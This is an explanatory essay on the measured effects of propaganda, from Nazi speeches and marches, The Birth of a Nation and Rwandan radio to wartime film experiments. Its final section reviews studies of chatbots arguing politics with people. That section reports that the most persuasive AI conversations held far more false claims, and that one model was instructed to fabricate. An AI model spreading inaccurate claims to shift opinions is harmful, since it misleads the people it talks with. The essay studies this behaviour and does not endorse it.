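Most of their estimates of how Hitler's speeches affected the Nazi vote were within a percentage point of zero. Between 1930 and July 1932, when the Nazi vote doubled, it grew slightly less in the places Hitler visited than elsewhere. The exception was the presidential runoff of April 1932. The incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, limited the campaign to six days and did not campaign himself, while Hitler hired a plane and made 21 appearances. Hitler lost by about sixteen points, and IFLScience's *Hitler's inflammatory campaign speeches weren't the deciding factor in Nazi Party rise* puts the gain from his speeches at one to two points in the areas where he spoke.

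Selb and Munzert discuss the limits of the comparison at length. They measured the effect on whole counties rather than on the people in the hall, many of whom were probably Nazi voters already. They also measured what Hitler's speeches added to the Party's other campaigning, such as leafleting and local meetings. And a speech might have raised money or recruited members without changing the vote. But they found no consistent sign of a hidden effect when they varied the distance from the speech, the size of the crowd and the number of visits. Contemporaries and many later historians had inferred the power of the speeches from the Party's growth.

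*Going Viral* (Caprettini, Caesmann and colleagues, 2025), a study of Nazi marches, reached a different conclusion. It used police records to trace the routes of marches through Hamburg in 1932, then tracked the vote in 622 precincts over six elections. The Nazi vote share rose almost 2 percentage points more along the routes than in the least exposed areas, and the gain shrank with distance from the routes.

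The average effect combines gains in some places with losses in others. Marches increased the number of precincts with very high Nazi support, but seem to have driven voters away where the Party was weak. The effects also spread to places the marchers never went. Caprettini and colleagues used deaths in the 1918 influenza epidemic to identify neighbourhoods with close social ties, reasoning that areas with similar outbreaks had probably had a lot of contact. Fourteen years later, Nazi support spread from the marching routes to neighbourhoods linked to them in this way. This indirect effect made up as much as half of the total effect and lasted at least a year.

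Both studies could be right. A speech mostly reaches people who decide to attend, whereas a march also reaches people who didn't choose to see it. Precincts are also much smaller than counties, so a local change is easier to detect. And if Hitler's speeches attracted some voters and repelled others, as the marches did, the average effect in a county could be close to zero even if the speeches changed many votes. But the study of marches covered only Hamburg, while Selb and Munzert covered the whole country, so we can't assume that marches worked equally well everywhere.

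The marches come closest of all these cases to separating emotion from information, since a column of men in uniform makes almost no factual claims. It does show that the Party has many disciplined supporters, and some people may have voted for the Nazis because they looked likely to win. The study therefore shows that propaganda can work with hardly any argument, but not that the marches worked through emotion alone. The backlash also counts against Eisenstein's theory of reflexes, since the same marches attracted some people and repelled others.

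### *The Birth of a Nation*

The best-known evidence on a single feature film concerns D. W. Griffith's *The Birth of a Nation* (1915), an American film about two white families during the Civil War and Reconstruction. Reconstruction was the period after the war when the federal government tried to secure the rights of freed slaves in the South. The film's heroes are the Ku Klux Klan, a real terrorist organisation that had dissolved in the 1870s. In one scene a freedman, played by a white actor in blackface, chases a young white woman until she jumps off a cliff, and the Klan lynches him. *Jud Süß* later used much the same device, presenting a woman's suicide as grounds for killing a man from the out-group.

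Griffith insisted that the film was accurate and reportedly offered $10,000 to anyone who found a factual error. About 10 million Americans saw it in two years.

The film also reached different places at different times. Showing it took special equipment and an orchestra, so companies toured with it for nearly five years and got to about 620 counties. In an article named after the film, *The Birth of a Nation*, Ang (2023) used newspaper advertisements to work out when it arrived in each county. In the month after it arrived, a county was about four times as likely to have a lynching, and the rate of race riots rose by a similar amount.

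Lynchings and riots were very rare, however. Only fifteen of the counties that showed the film had either in the following year, and neither increase is statistically significant by the usual test. Ang also randomly reassigned the film's arrival dates 500 times to see how often chance would produce as large a jump. This happened twice for lynchings and about 7 percent of the time for riots, so the result for lynchings is suggestive and the one for riots is weaker. No similar increase followed *Mickey*, a hugely popular comedy of 1918.

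Ang's larger claim concerns the second Klan, founded in Georgia in November 1915, about nine months after the film's premiere. By 1930, 56 percent of the counties that had shown the film had had a Klan chapter, compared with 25 percent of the others. But the counties that showed the film were also bigger and more urban, so this gap doesn't isolate the film's effect. Ang therefore compared counties that had a theatre in 1914 with those that didn't. A theatre made it much easier to show the film, and he argues that it had no other connection with the Klan's later growth. This method gives an estimated effect of 66 percentage points, about twice the raw gap.

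The adjustment doubles the estimated effect, so it deserves some suspicion. Ang attributes the increase to two things: some showings left no advertisement, and distributors sought wealthy audiences while the Klan recruited lower down the social scale. He also ran some good checks. Theatres did not predict Klan chapters in Kansas, where the governor banned the film, and neither did theatres that opened elsewhere after the tour ended. A weak positive relationship would be easy to miss in a single state, but the Kansas estimates were, if anything, negative.

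Kaestner (2023), in *A Critique of "The Birth of a Nation"*, rejects the whole analysis as ill-conceived, badly carried out and misleading, and argues that historians had already explained the Klan's rapid rise and fall. The timing partly supports this objection. The data contain only five chapters from before the end of 1919, when the film's tour finished, and 1,047 by 1925. In June 1920, the Klan set up a recruiting department. The film may have made recruiting easier, but it did not produce this growth on its own.

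### How many viewers did the film persuade?

Ang's figures can be used to work out a persuasion rate, which is the share of people who change after meeting a message, out of those who were not already convinced. A difference between places mixes up viewers with people who never saw the film, and the persuasion rate corrects for this:

*persuasion rate = (difference in outcome ÷ difference in exposure) ÷ share not already convinced*

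Ang compares states and estimates that, in areas that showed the film, it raised the share of eligible men (white and born in the United States) who joined the Klan by 13 percentage points. He estimates that 69 percent of those men saw it. If no viewers would have joined otherwise, the film persuaded 0.13 ÷ 0.69, or about 19 percent, of them. (Ang reports 18, presumably from unrounded figures.) In Kansas, which banned the film, about 7.5 percent of eligible men joined anyway. If the same share of viewers would have joined without seeing it, the film persuaded 0.19 ÷ 0.925, or about 20 percent, of the rest.

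That would mean the film led nearly one in five of these viewers to join the Klan. Ang compares this with five earlier studies of how media affect voting, which found rates of 4 to 20 percent, with an average of 10 percent. Joining the Klan takes far more commitment than voting, so a rate near the top of that range is hard to believe.

The inputs to this calculation are uncertain. The 69 percent figure assumes that white men bought two-thirds of the tickets. If they bought half, about 52 percent of them saw the film and the rate rises to 25 percent. The 13 percent figure is not statistically significant, so the true figure could be much lower or even zero. The formula also assumes that the film affected only people who watched it. If a man joined because his brother had seen the film and signed up, the calculation counts him as a persuaded viewer, which makes the film look more persuasive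 than it was.

People could also join the Klan without changing their minds. A man who already hated Black Americans may have learned from a cheering audience that his neighbours did too. Ang considers this likely and finds no change in how counties voted. In surveys from the 1970s, people in counties that had shown the film did have worse opinions of Black Americans, but the difference came mostly from people moving from mildly to extremely negative views, which again looks like amplification. The violence also looks like amplification, because it happened mainly in counties that already had more of it. But the film's estimated effect on Klan chapters was about as large in places with no record of racial violence. Prior prejudice made propaganda more effective in the German studies, but propaganda may not always require it.

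The film stirred up hatred, but it also encouraged reconciliation between white Northerners and white Southerners, who are on the same side at the end. *Reconciliation Narratives* (Esposito, Rotesi and colleagues, 2023) studied how the film's version of the Civil War affected attitudes to national reunification as well as racial discrimination. A white Northern viewer could become friendlier towards white Southerners while growing colder towards his Black neighbours.

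The original Klan did not burn crosses and had no standard white uniform. Griffith's Klansmen burn crosses and wear white robes, and the second Klan copied them, telling its members that the robes honoured the men of Reconstruction. People evidently adopted an invented practice, but this does not show that accuracy didn't matter to them. Griffith had told them the film was history, and many probably believed it. To find out whether accuracy mattered, Ang would have needed people in some counties to see an accurate film about Reconstruction, or to learn beforehand that this one was false.

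### Rwandan radio and its critics

The most extreme claims about propaganda's power concern Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a station that called for the extermination of Rwanda's Tutsi minority during the 1994 genocide. The genocide killed an estimated 800,000 to 1 million people. A United Nations tribunal later convicted two radio journalists of inciting genocide, and Straus's *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* describes the case as a textbook example of the power of hate speech.

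Rwanda is hilly, and many villages had no clear line to a transmitter. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages with good and bad reception, much as Adena and colleagues did for Germany. *Don't believe in propaganda?* (Blattman, 2010) summarised an early version of his study, in which full coverage increased violence by civilians by 65 percent and organised violence by 77 percent. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) attributes about 51,000 perpetrators to the station, or roughly 10 percent of the violence in the country. The two sets of figures are closer than they look, because the first compares a village that had full coverage with one that had none, while the second is a share of the national total, which includes places where few people could hear the station.

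The 10 percent of the violence attributed to the station is an enormous number of crimes, but on this estimate about 90 percent would have happened without it.

Yanagizawa-Drott found that the broadcasts caused more militia violence through spillover into neighbouring villages than in the villages that could hear them. His 2012 working paper includes a model in which radio helps people act together, whether or not it persuades them of anything. If people are more willing to join a massacre when they expect others to join, a broadcast that everyone knows everyone else has heard can start one without changing anyone's opinion of Tutsis.

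In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, Danning objects that the study measures whether people could receive the station, not whether they listened. He argues that researchers need to know a population's habits well before they use reception as a stand-in for listening. Danning announced the article on the website of FIRE, an American free-speech group with an obvious interest in the answer, but the objection is fair and also applies to counts of cinema seats. It doesn't refute the estimate by itself. If reception was effectively random, villages with a signal were more violent because of the signal, however few people had a set. But if hardly anyone listened, each listener must have had a very large influence, and at some point it becomes more likely that villages with good reception differed in some other way, for instance by being easier for militias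 to reach.

Straus makes a different objection, that the broadcasts "take on significance only when situated in a broader context of violence." Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011) points out that Yanagizawa-Drott's method can't disprove this. Every village in the comparison was in a country where the killing was already being organised. The study estimates what radio added under those conditions, not what the same broadcasts would have done in peacetime.

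It doesn't separate emotion from information either. Accuracy also describes only part of what the broadcasts did, because a call to kill someone is an instruction, which is neither true nor false.

### The gap in the evidence on Soviet film

None of these studies covers Soviet film, and it would be hard to repeat them there. They all require places where exposure to the propaganda differed, and a record of what people in those places later thought or did. Exposure to Soviet film did differ, since many villages had no cinema in the 1920s and film reached them at different times. Records of its effects are harder to find, because the Soviet Union held no competitive elections and its researchers asked filmgoers mostly about their tastes. A historian might still compare villages that got a projector early with similar ones that got it late, using something the state did count, such as how many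 men volunteered for the army in 1941.

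## What controlled experiments with film and video show

Experimenters decide who sees a film, so they can create the comparison that historians of Soviet film lack. The best-known early experiments come from the United States, where in 1919 a government board gave the psychologists Karl Lashley and John B. Watson $6,000 to find out how films about venereal disease affected their audiences. According to The Bioscope's *Fit to win* (2009), they showed one such film to about 5,000 people, including doctors, sailors, railway workers and soldiers. The film opened with pictures of diseased bodies, then told a story about five army recruits, three of whom catch gonorrhoea or syphilis.

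The film horrified most of the people who saw it, though the doctors and nurses were bored. Viewers came away with general impressions rather than accurate knowledge, and some were still confused about what caused the diseases. Lashley and Watson had trouble finding any specific effect on viewers, apart from a temporary loss of interest in sex. They thought the film's emotional appeal did little to change minds, and that the film was more useful for teaching a few basic facts.

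### Schoolchildren in Illinois

Ten years later, the psychologists Peterson and Thurstone found much larger effects when they tested commercial films on children in small Illinois towns (*Motion Pictures and the Social Attitudes of Children*, 1933). They gave the children a list of statements about, for example, the Chinese, and asked them to tick the ones they agreed with. Each statement had a value on a scale of roughly 0 to 11, and a child's score was the median value of the ticked statements. A week or two later the children saw a film, and the next morning they filled in the form again.

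| Film | Attitude measured | Average shift the next day | How much remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Birth of a Nation* | Towards Black Americans | 1.48, less favourable | 62% after 5 months |
| *Son of the Gods* | Towards the Chinese | 1.31, more favourable | 60% after 19 months |
| *All Quiet on the Western Front* | Towards war | 0.68, less favourable | Reversed after 8 months |
| *The Criminal Code* | Towards punishing criminals | 0.50, less favourable | 78% after 9 months |
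| *Four Sons* | Towards Germans | 0.38, more favourable | All of it after 6 months |
| *Welcome Danger* | Towards the Chinese | 0.17, less favourable | – |
| *Alibi* | Towards punishing criminals | 0.07, not significant | – |
| *The Valiant* | Towards capital punishment | 0.05, not significant | – |
| *Hide Out* | Towards prohibition | None | – |

(The figure of 1.31 covers the 117 students who took part in the first follow-up. The later follow-ups reached fewer children than the original tests.)

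*The Birth of a Nation*, which may have increased racial violence when it first toured, had the largest effect. The 434 children who saw the 1931 sound version began with an average score of 7.46, on the side of the scale favourable to Black people, and ended near 6, close to neutral. Their town, Crystal Lake, had no Black residents, and the school superintendent thought very few of the children had ever known or seen a Black person. The film therefore did more than amplify existing hatred, which is all that Kershaw's argument might lead one to expect. But the children's goodwill was based on little experience, which may have made it easy to change.

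*Son of the Gods* moved attitudes almost as far in the other direction. Its hero is an attractive young man whom people like but never quite accept because they think he is Chinese. The effect was much larger than that of *Welcome Danger*, a Harold Lloyd comedy with Chinese gangsters, so hostile films were not always the more powerful ones. (The children who saw *Son of the Gods* also started with a lower opinion of the Chinese, which gave them more room to improve.)

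Children who saw *Street of Chance*, whose main character is a likeable gambler, judged gambling much more harshly afterwards. A film can therefore make an offender attractive and still turn its audience against the offence, which bears on the argument about whether sympathy for the villain weakens *Jud Süß*.

An obvious weakness of these experiments is that Peterson and Thurstone compared the children only with their own earlier answers, not with similar children who hadn't seen the film. The children wrote their names on the forms and answered the same questions shortly before and after a special screening, so some probably guessed what the researchers were looking for. Guessing can't explain all the results, because it should have produced an effect for *Hide Out* and *Alibi* too. *Alibi* had no measurable effect on the children, even though a big-city censorship board had banned it as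 antisocial.

The missing control group matters more for the follow-ups. Eight months after seeing *All Quiet on the Western Front*, the children in the town of Paxton were more favourable to war than before the film. Peterson and Thurstone could not explain this and supposed that some other propaganda had reached the town. If outside events could move opinion that far in Paxton, they could also have moved it in Crystal Lake, so the 62 percent figure may be too high or too low.

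### *Why We Fight*

The US Army had a theory of propaganda almost opposite to Eisenstein's. In 1942 its chief of staff, George Marshall, asked the Hollywood director Frank Capra to make *Why We Fight*, a series of factual films explaining the war to recruits. According to *Milestones in Mass Communication Research* (Lowery and De Fleur, 1983), the Army assumed that the films would teach recruits the facts, and that knowing them would make recruits more willing to serve. But Capra also used music, montage, trick photography and some acted scenes to make the documentary footage more vivid.

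Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield published the Army's tests of these films in 1949. Their test of *The Battle of Britain* involved 4,200 men, half of whom saw the film. They could not easily split up army units, so they paired whole companies that were similar in age, region of birth and test scores. About a week after the screening, both groups filled in an anonymous questionnaire, which the researchers presented as a general survey of soldiers' opinions.

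| What the men answered | Did not see the film | Saw the film | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew why German bombers failed to destroy British planes on the ground | 21% | 78% | 57 points |
| Said British resistance had prevented an invasion | 48% | 70% | 22 points |
| Said Germany's bombing was an attempt to invade and conquer England | 43% | 58% | 15 points |
| Wanted to fight overseas rather than serve at home | 38% | 41% | 3 points |
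| Thought unconditional surrender was important | 60% | 62% | 2 points |

Differences of less than about 6 points could easily be due to chance. The film taught facts very well and changed many men's interpretation of the battle, but it had no detectable effect on the men's willingness to fight and did little to improve their general opinion of the British. The other *Why We Fight* films that the researchers tested gave similar results.

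The men learned from *The Battle of Britain* without becoming keener to fight, and distrust does not explain why. About 65 percent of them thought the film gave a true picture, and another 33 percent thought it was essentially true but sometimes one-sided. Most of them liked it. More than a quarter worked out that its purpose was to raise their morale or make them want to kill the enemy, and they still tended to like it.

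Hovland and his colleagues suggested that recruits had already learned the case for the war from newspapers and newsreels, so another film could add little. They also pointed out that a man's willingness to fight depends on his family and his fear of death. Both explanations are plausible, and the second would explain how a man could accept the arguments for the war and still be unwilling to fight.

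The films already appealed to feeling, with scenes of German brutality and civilians under bombardment, yet the men who saw *The Battle of Britain* resented the enemy only 1 to 4 points more than those who did not. This result is as hard to reconcile with Eisenstein's theory as with Marshall's.

The Army's researchers also tested Hitler's advice that propaganda should present only one side. In a 1949 summary of their book, the Social Science Research Council reported that including opposing arguments worked better on men who initially disagreed, and on men with more schooling or higher test scores. One-sided messages worked better on less able men who already agreed. Hitler's advice therefore suits a propagandist trying to keep supporters, but not one trying to win over opponents.

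Soldiers also noticed poor documentary work, and some complained that *The Battle of Britain* showed the same German plane being shot down several times. In another test, men watching a newsreel pressed one button when they liked what they saw and another when they didn't. They liked real combat, lost interest when somebody just talked, and preferred realistic footage to scenes with actors. Lowery and De Fleur call these findings tentative because of how the researchers chose the men, but the findings fit German soldiers' complaints about staged newsreels.

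### The sleeper effect

Hovland's team questioned one group of men five days after they saw *The Battle of Britain* and another group nine weeks after. The men forgot facts at the normal rate, but some of the film's effects on opinion grew. The team called this delayed increase the sleeper effect.

Later psychologists narrowed the term "sleeper effect" to messages that people have a reason to distrust, such as a political claim from an opposing party. Suppose that 40 percent of people who haven't heard a claim agree with it. Among people who hear it from a source they distrust, 40 percent agree the next day and 50 percent agree two months later. The message seems to fail at first, but it raises agreement by 10 percentage points once the distrust has worn off.

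The first explanation was that people forget the source of a message. Hovland and other researchers tested this by attributing the same messages to trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. The trusted sources persuaded more people at first, but their advantage faded, while the effect of the distrusted sources stayed the same or grew slightly. However, people could still name the distrusted source when asked. Hovland therefore proposed that people remember both the claim and its source but stop connecting them, so the claim comes to mind without the reason for doubting it.

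*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) describes the sleeper effect as notoriously hard to obtain or replicate. In their experiments, it mostly appeared when people learned after the message, not before it, that the source was unreliable. They argued that the message and the warning act like two opposing messages, and that the one people receive second fades faster. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) combined the available studies in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* and found the same pattern. The effect was also stronger when people were able and motivated to think about the message, and it depended on both the arguments and the warning having a strong initial impact.

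Distrust doesn't easily explain the Army's original result, because almost all the recruits thought *The Battle of Britain* was basically true. It also doesn't fit the German newsreel very well. Germans knew beforehand that the newsreel came from the government, and people warned in advance seldom show the effect. The effect is more likely with a film that viewers believe at first and later learn is false. Someone who saw the Soviet film about Katyn and then heard that the Soviets had done the killing might reject the film at the time, but years later remember only something about German guilt.

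### Absorption in a story

Feature films might persuade in a way that army documentaries do not. People absorbed in a story give it their attention, picture its events and share the characters' feelings, a state psychologists call narrative transportation. They then have less attention to spare for objections and less desire to interrupt a good story by raising them. For example, a viewer worried about Dorothea in *Jud Süß* is less likely to ask whether she existed.

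If this is right, accuracy matters less during a gripping story than during a lecture, because the audience is not checking it. But absorption works just as well for a true story as for a false one, and it wears off, so viewers can question the story afterwards.

Transportation would help explain why *All Quiet on the Western Front* changed children's attitudes to war while *Journey's End*, another admired anti-war film, hardly did. Peterson and Thurstone thought *Journey's End* was too sophisticated for schoolchildren, who may therefore have been less absorbed in it. But they did not measure absorption, and the two films played in different towns.

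*Examining the Persuasive Effects of Health Communication in Short Videos*, a 2023 review, found the evidence on narrative techniques inconclusive. In one study it covers, videos that told a story about influenza had more effect than informational videos on how threatening people thought the disease was. But the stories had no advantage in changing people's intentions, behavior or belief that they could protect themselves. The reviewers suggest this was because the stories focused on how influenza spreads and included little about how well vaccination works. Stories may need to show people what to do as well as frighten them.

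The choice of speaker may matter more than the choice between story and fact. *More than scientists*, a 2025 study of climate videos, found that features of the speaker accounted for over 21 percent of the variation between videos in how motivated viewers felt. Older, attractive men filmed outdoors did best. Simple measures of the wording, such as its length and whether it looked to the future, accounted for about 3 percent. These measures would miss most of what makes an argument good, so the comparison probably understates the influence of the words. Still, it suggests that the stars of *Jud Süß* may have made the film more persuasive as well as drawing audiences to it.

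### Video and text

Films differ from written propaganda in their pictures and sound as well as their stories. The Army found early on that moving pictures are not always more effective than still ones. Recruits who saw a film about map reading scored 46.6 percent on a test, those who saw still pictures with a lecture scored 48.2 percent, and those who had neither scored 39.5 percent.

Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, ran a much larger test with 7,609 Americans and 72 video clips. Forty-eight clips were political advertisements and 24 were popular YouTube videos about COVID-19. For each topic, they randomly assigned people to watch the clip, read a detailed transcript that also described the pictures, or see nothing. People who had watched the clip or read the transcript then said whether they believed the event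 it showed had really happened, such as Senator Bernie Sanders calling for free public college. Everyone also said whether they agreed with the clip's message, in this case that public college should be free.

Wittenberg and colleagues measured the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary:

| Comparison | Political advertisements | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
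| Belief that the event happened: video compared with text | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the message: video compared with text | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Agreement with the message: text compared with nothing | 0.07 | 0.14 |

A shift of 0.26 would move someone from the middle of a group of 100 people to about 60th place, while a shift of 0.08 would move them to about 53rd. Video therefore made people noticeably surer that something had happened but only slightly more likely to agree with the message. This pattern was very consistent across clips, since video's largest advantage in changing attitudes was smaller than its smallest advantage in making people believe the event.

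Because the transcript contained the same information as the video, these figures give a rough idea of how much of a video's persuasive effect comes from something other than information:

*non-informational share = (video − text) ÷ (video − nothing)*

For the advertisements this is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.07), or about 53 percent, and for the COVID-19 clips it is 0.11 ÷ (0.11 + 0.14), or 44 percent. That share includes the effects of faces, voices and music, and a video may also be easier to follow than a transcript, so the share is not a measure of emotion. Some of the text's effect may also have been emotional, since a sad story can move people on paper.

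The difference between believing that an event happened and accepting a film's message helps explain the Soviet film about Katyn, which showed real doctors and bodies but made a false accusation. Viewers may be right to believe what they see on screen, because the false part of a deceptive film is often its explanation of the footage.

A good newspaper article is more interesting than a bare transcript, so it might do better against video. On the other hand, people scrolling through social media may stop for a video and skip the text, and an experiment that makes everyone pay attention would miss that advantage. Wittenberg and colleagues also questioned people immediately after each clip, so the effects they found may not last. They used real footage, so their results may not apply to synthetic video.

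None of these experiments tested the effect of accuracy separately. *The Birth of a Nation* changed children's attitudes although it badly distorted history, which shows that a film doesn't need to be accurate to persuade children who know little about its subject. Nobody tested whether a warning would have protected them.

### How far the results apply to a dictatorship

Most participants in these experiments saw one film, or a few minutes of video, in a country where they could hear other views. A German child of the 1930s saw many films that matched what teachers and youth leaders taught. Many small effects might add up to a large one, or later films might add almost nothing. At Mooseheart, in Illinois, Peterson and Thurstone showed about 600 children two anti-war films, *All Quiet on the Western Front* and *Journey's End*. Together the films moved attitudes by 0.46, less than *All Quiet*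 alone had in Paxton, and only 22 percent of the effect remained after four months. The two groups of children may have differed in other ways, but the result provides no evidence that effects simply add up.

The American recruits were closer to a dictatorship's audience. They were young men under orders, partly cut off from civilian life, watching a film their own government had made to influence them. The film still failed to make them want to fight. A similar film might have had just as little effect on German recruits, who also had families and were also afraid of dying. But a dictatorship doesn't need enthusiasm from a soldier it can punish for refusing to fight. It may gain more from changing his beliefs about who started the war, and *The Battle of Britain* was fairly good at changing such beliefs.

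The experiments on children are consistent with the German survey in which people who grew up under the Nazis remained unusually antisemitic, but they don't show that children are easier to persuade than adults. Peterson and Thurstone also tested *The Criminal Code* on college students, and it changed their attitudes by 0.49, about as much as it changed younger pupils' attitudes. Knowing little about a subject may matter more than being young. If so, German adults who had met few or no Jews were in much the same position as the children of Crystal Lake.

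Viewers in a free society can also tell each other that a film did not move them, which was riskier in Nazi Germany. A viewer whose friends all seem to agree with a film may come to agree with it too, or at least pretend to. Researchers who question people one at a time would miss this effect.

A monopoly on information may do more to make a film's effect last than to increase its initial strength. The children in Paxton turned against war after one film, but something had reversed that change within eight months. A government that controls the schools, newspapers and radio can try to prevent such a reversal.

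## How conversational AI changes opinions: claims, emotion and accuracy

Unlike a film, which shows every viewer the same thing, a chatbot can answer objections. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, AI systems that learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. Researchers have instructed these models to argue about politics with tens of thousands of people, and then checked whether the models' claims were true. This research comes closer than the film experiments to showing whether accuracy matters.

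### The standard experiment

In most of these experiments, participants first rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them either to talk with a model instructed to argue for the statement or to a control group, whose members chat about something else or have no conversation. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

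Suppose both groups start with an average of 40. The people who talked to the persuasive model end at 52, and the control group ends at 42. The effect is 10 points, not 12, because the control group moved 2 points without any persuasion.

These are points on a scale of agreement, not percentages of people. An effect of 10 points might mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people changed their minds completely.

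### What made the models more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments of this kind with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most advanced models tested, such as GPT-4.5, date from early 2025 and are now well behind the best, so current systems may be more persuasive than the paper's figures suggest. Its comparisons between methods are more likely to still be accurate.

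| Change to the model or its instructions | Gain in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in its initial training | 1.6 points |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | 3.5 points |
| A second model picks the reply it predicts will persuade most (open models) | 2.3 points |
| The same method with commercial models | 0.6 points |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, compared with instructions simply to persuade | 2.3 points |
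| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 points |

Larger models were reliably more persuasive only among those the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, not among commercial models, which companies adapt by methods they don't publish. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, but OpenAI's changes between them increased persuasiveness by more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation.

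Picking the most promising reply raised one small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o, so persuasive AI doesn't have to come from a large company.

Personal information made models only slightly more persuasive, even when they knew the participant's age, party and reasons for their opinion. If the effect of written arguments depended on the audience's class and trade as much as Eisenstein thought the effect of film did, knowing whom they were talking to should have helped models much more.

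Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, showed with 4,829 participants that people also change their views after just reading a message from a model. Conversation seems to persuade more. GPT-4o's written messages shifted opinions by 6.1 points, and its conversations shifted them by about 3 points more. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interaction, but their studies were smaller.

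### Facts, stories and moral appeals

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues randomly gave each model one of eight sets of instructions. The basic version told it only to be persuasive, and the others told it to use a particular strategy, such as telling stories or appealing to the participant's moral values. Instructions to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic version. The next best instructions beat the basic version by only 1.4 points. Moral appeals and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing, did worse than the basic version.

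This finding challenges the view that mass persuasion works mainly through emotion. But the experiment did not directly test emotional mobilisation, because none of the strategies was designed to arouse fear, pride or hatred. Storytelling came closest, but it relied partly on personal experiences, which put the models at a disadvantage because they have none. A good story in a film might still be more persuasive than a good list of facts.

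In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. In Canada, talking to a chatbot that favoured the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, raised the share of people intending to vote for him by 7.2 percentage points, but by only 2.5 points when the chatbot was told to avoid facts and evidence. The same restriction made no significant difference to voting intentions for his Liberal opponent, Mark Carney, or for either of the two candidates in Poland. Banning facts may also make a model worse at conversation generally, so even the Poilievre result doesn't isolate the effect of removing facts.

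Lin and colleagues also classified the strategies the chatbots used without being instructed to. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that, among 27 strategies, supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of success, while emotional appeals were rarer and less persuasive.

### More claims and more false ones

Claim density is the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, whether true or false. It would include "Rail fares rose by 5 percent last year" but not "rail fares are a disgrace." Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used GPT-4o to find 466,769 such claims, and a version of it with web search to rate the accuracy of each. On a sample of 198 messages, the automated counts and ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers.

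The strategies that produced more claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. The correlation was 0.77, but with only eight strategies it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.99. The pattern across all the experimental conditions is better evidence, because claim density accounted for 44 percent of the differences in persuasiveness there, and for 75 percent among commercial models.

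The checking model rated 81 percent of the claims as more accurate than inaccurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. The March version's claims were accurate 62 percent of the time when it was instructed to use information, and 78 percent of the time with other instructions.

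To see how far persuasion could go, the researchers used a statistical model to pick out the conversations likely to persuade most. These moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. They also had far more claims in them:

| | All conversations | Most persuasive conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share inaccurate | 16% | 30% |
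| Inaccurate claims (approximate) | 1 | 7 |
| Accurate claims (approximate) | 5 | 16 |

The last two rows are rough estimates because they come from multiplying averages. People in the most persuasive conversations saw about seven times as many false claims as usual, but also about three times as many true ones. The false claims may have accompanied the persuasion without causing it.

The researchers tried to test this by telling one model to make things up. It was no more persuasive than before, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points, so the instruction hardly changed what people read. Better evidence comes from comparing conversations with the same number of claims, where those with more false claims were not more persuasive. A commentator for Science Media Centre Spain also noted that neither this paper nor Lin and colleagues' study shows false information to be more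 persuasive. A simpler explanation is that a model told to keep producing facts runs out of good ones and turns to doubtful ones.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined earlier studies that directly compared models with people and found almost no difference in persuasiveness on average. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, against much stronger human persuaders. In its first three experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy issues by text, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

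| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of an online survey panel | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

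All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and could win up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, they practised against the AI, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and could look up what the AI would have said in their place. This coaching may have helped a little, but the improvement was too small to rule out chance.

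The researchers also estimated each persuader's effect separately, because averages could hide a few exceptional individuals. The most persuasive human was a coached debater, with an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with about 14 for the AI. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

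In 71 percent of the human conversations, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and the AI outperformed them by 6.0 points. The persuaders chose their own approach, so those who relied mainly on facts may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. Still, the result gives no sign that experienced human persuaders have an emotional technique in text that models lack.

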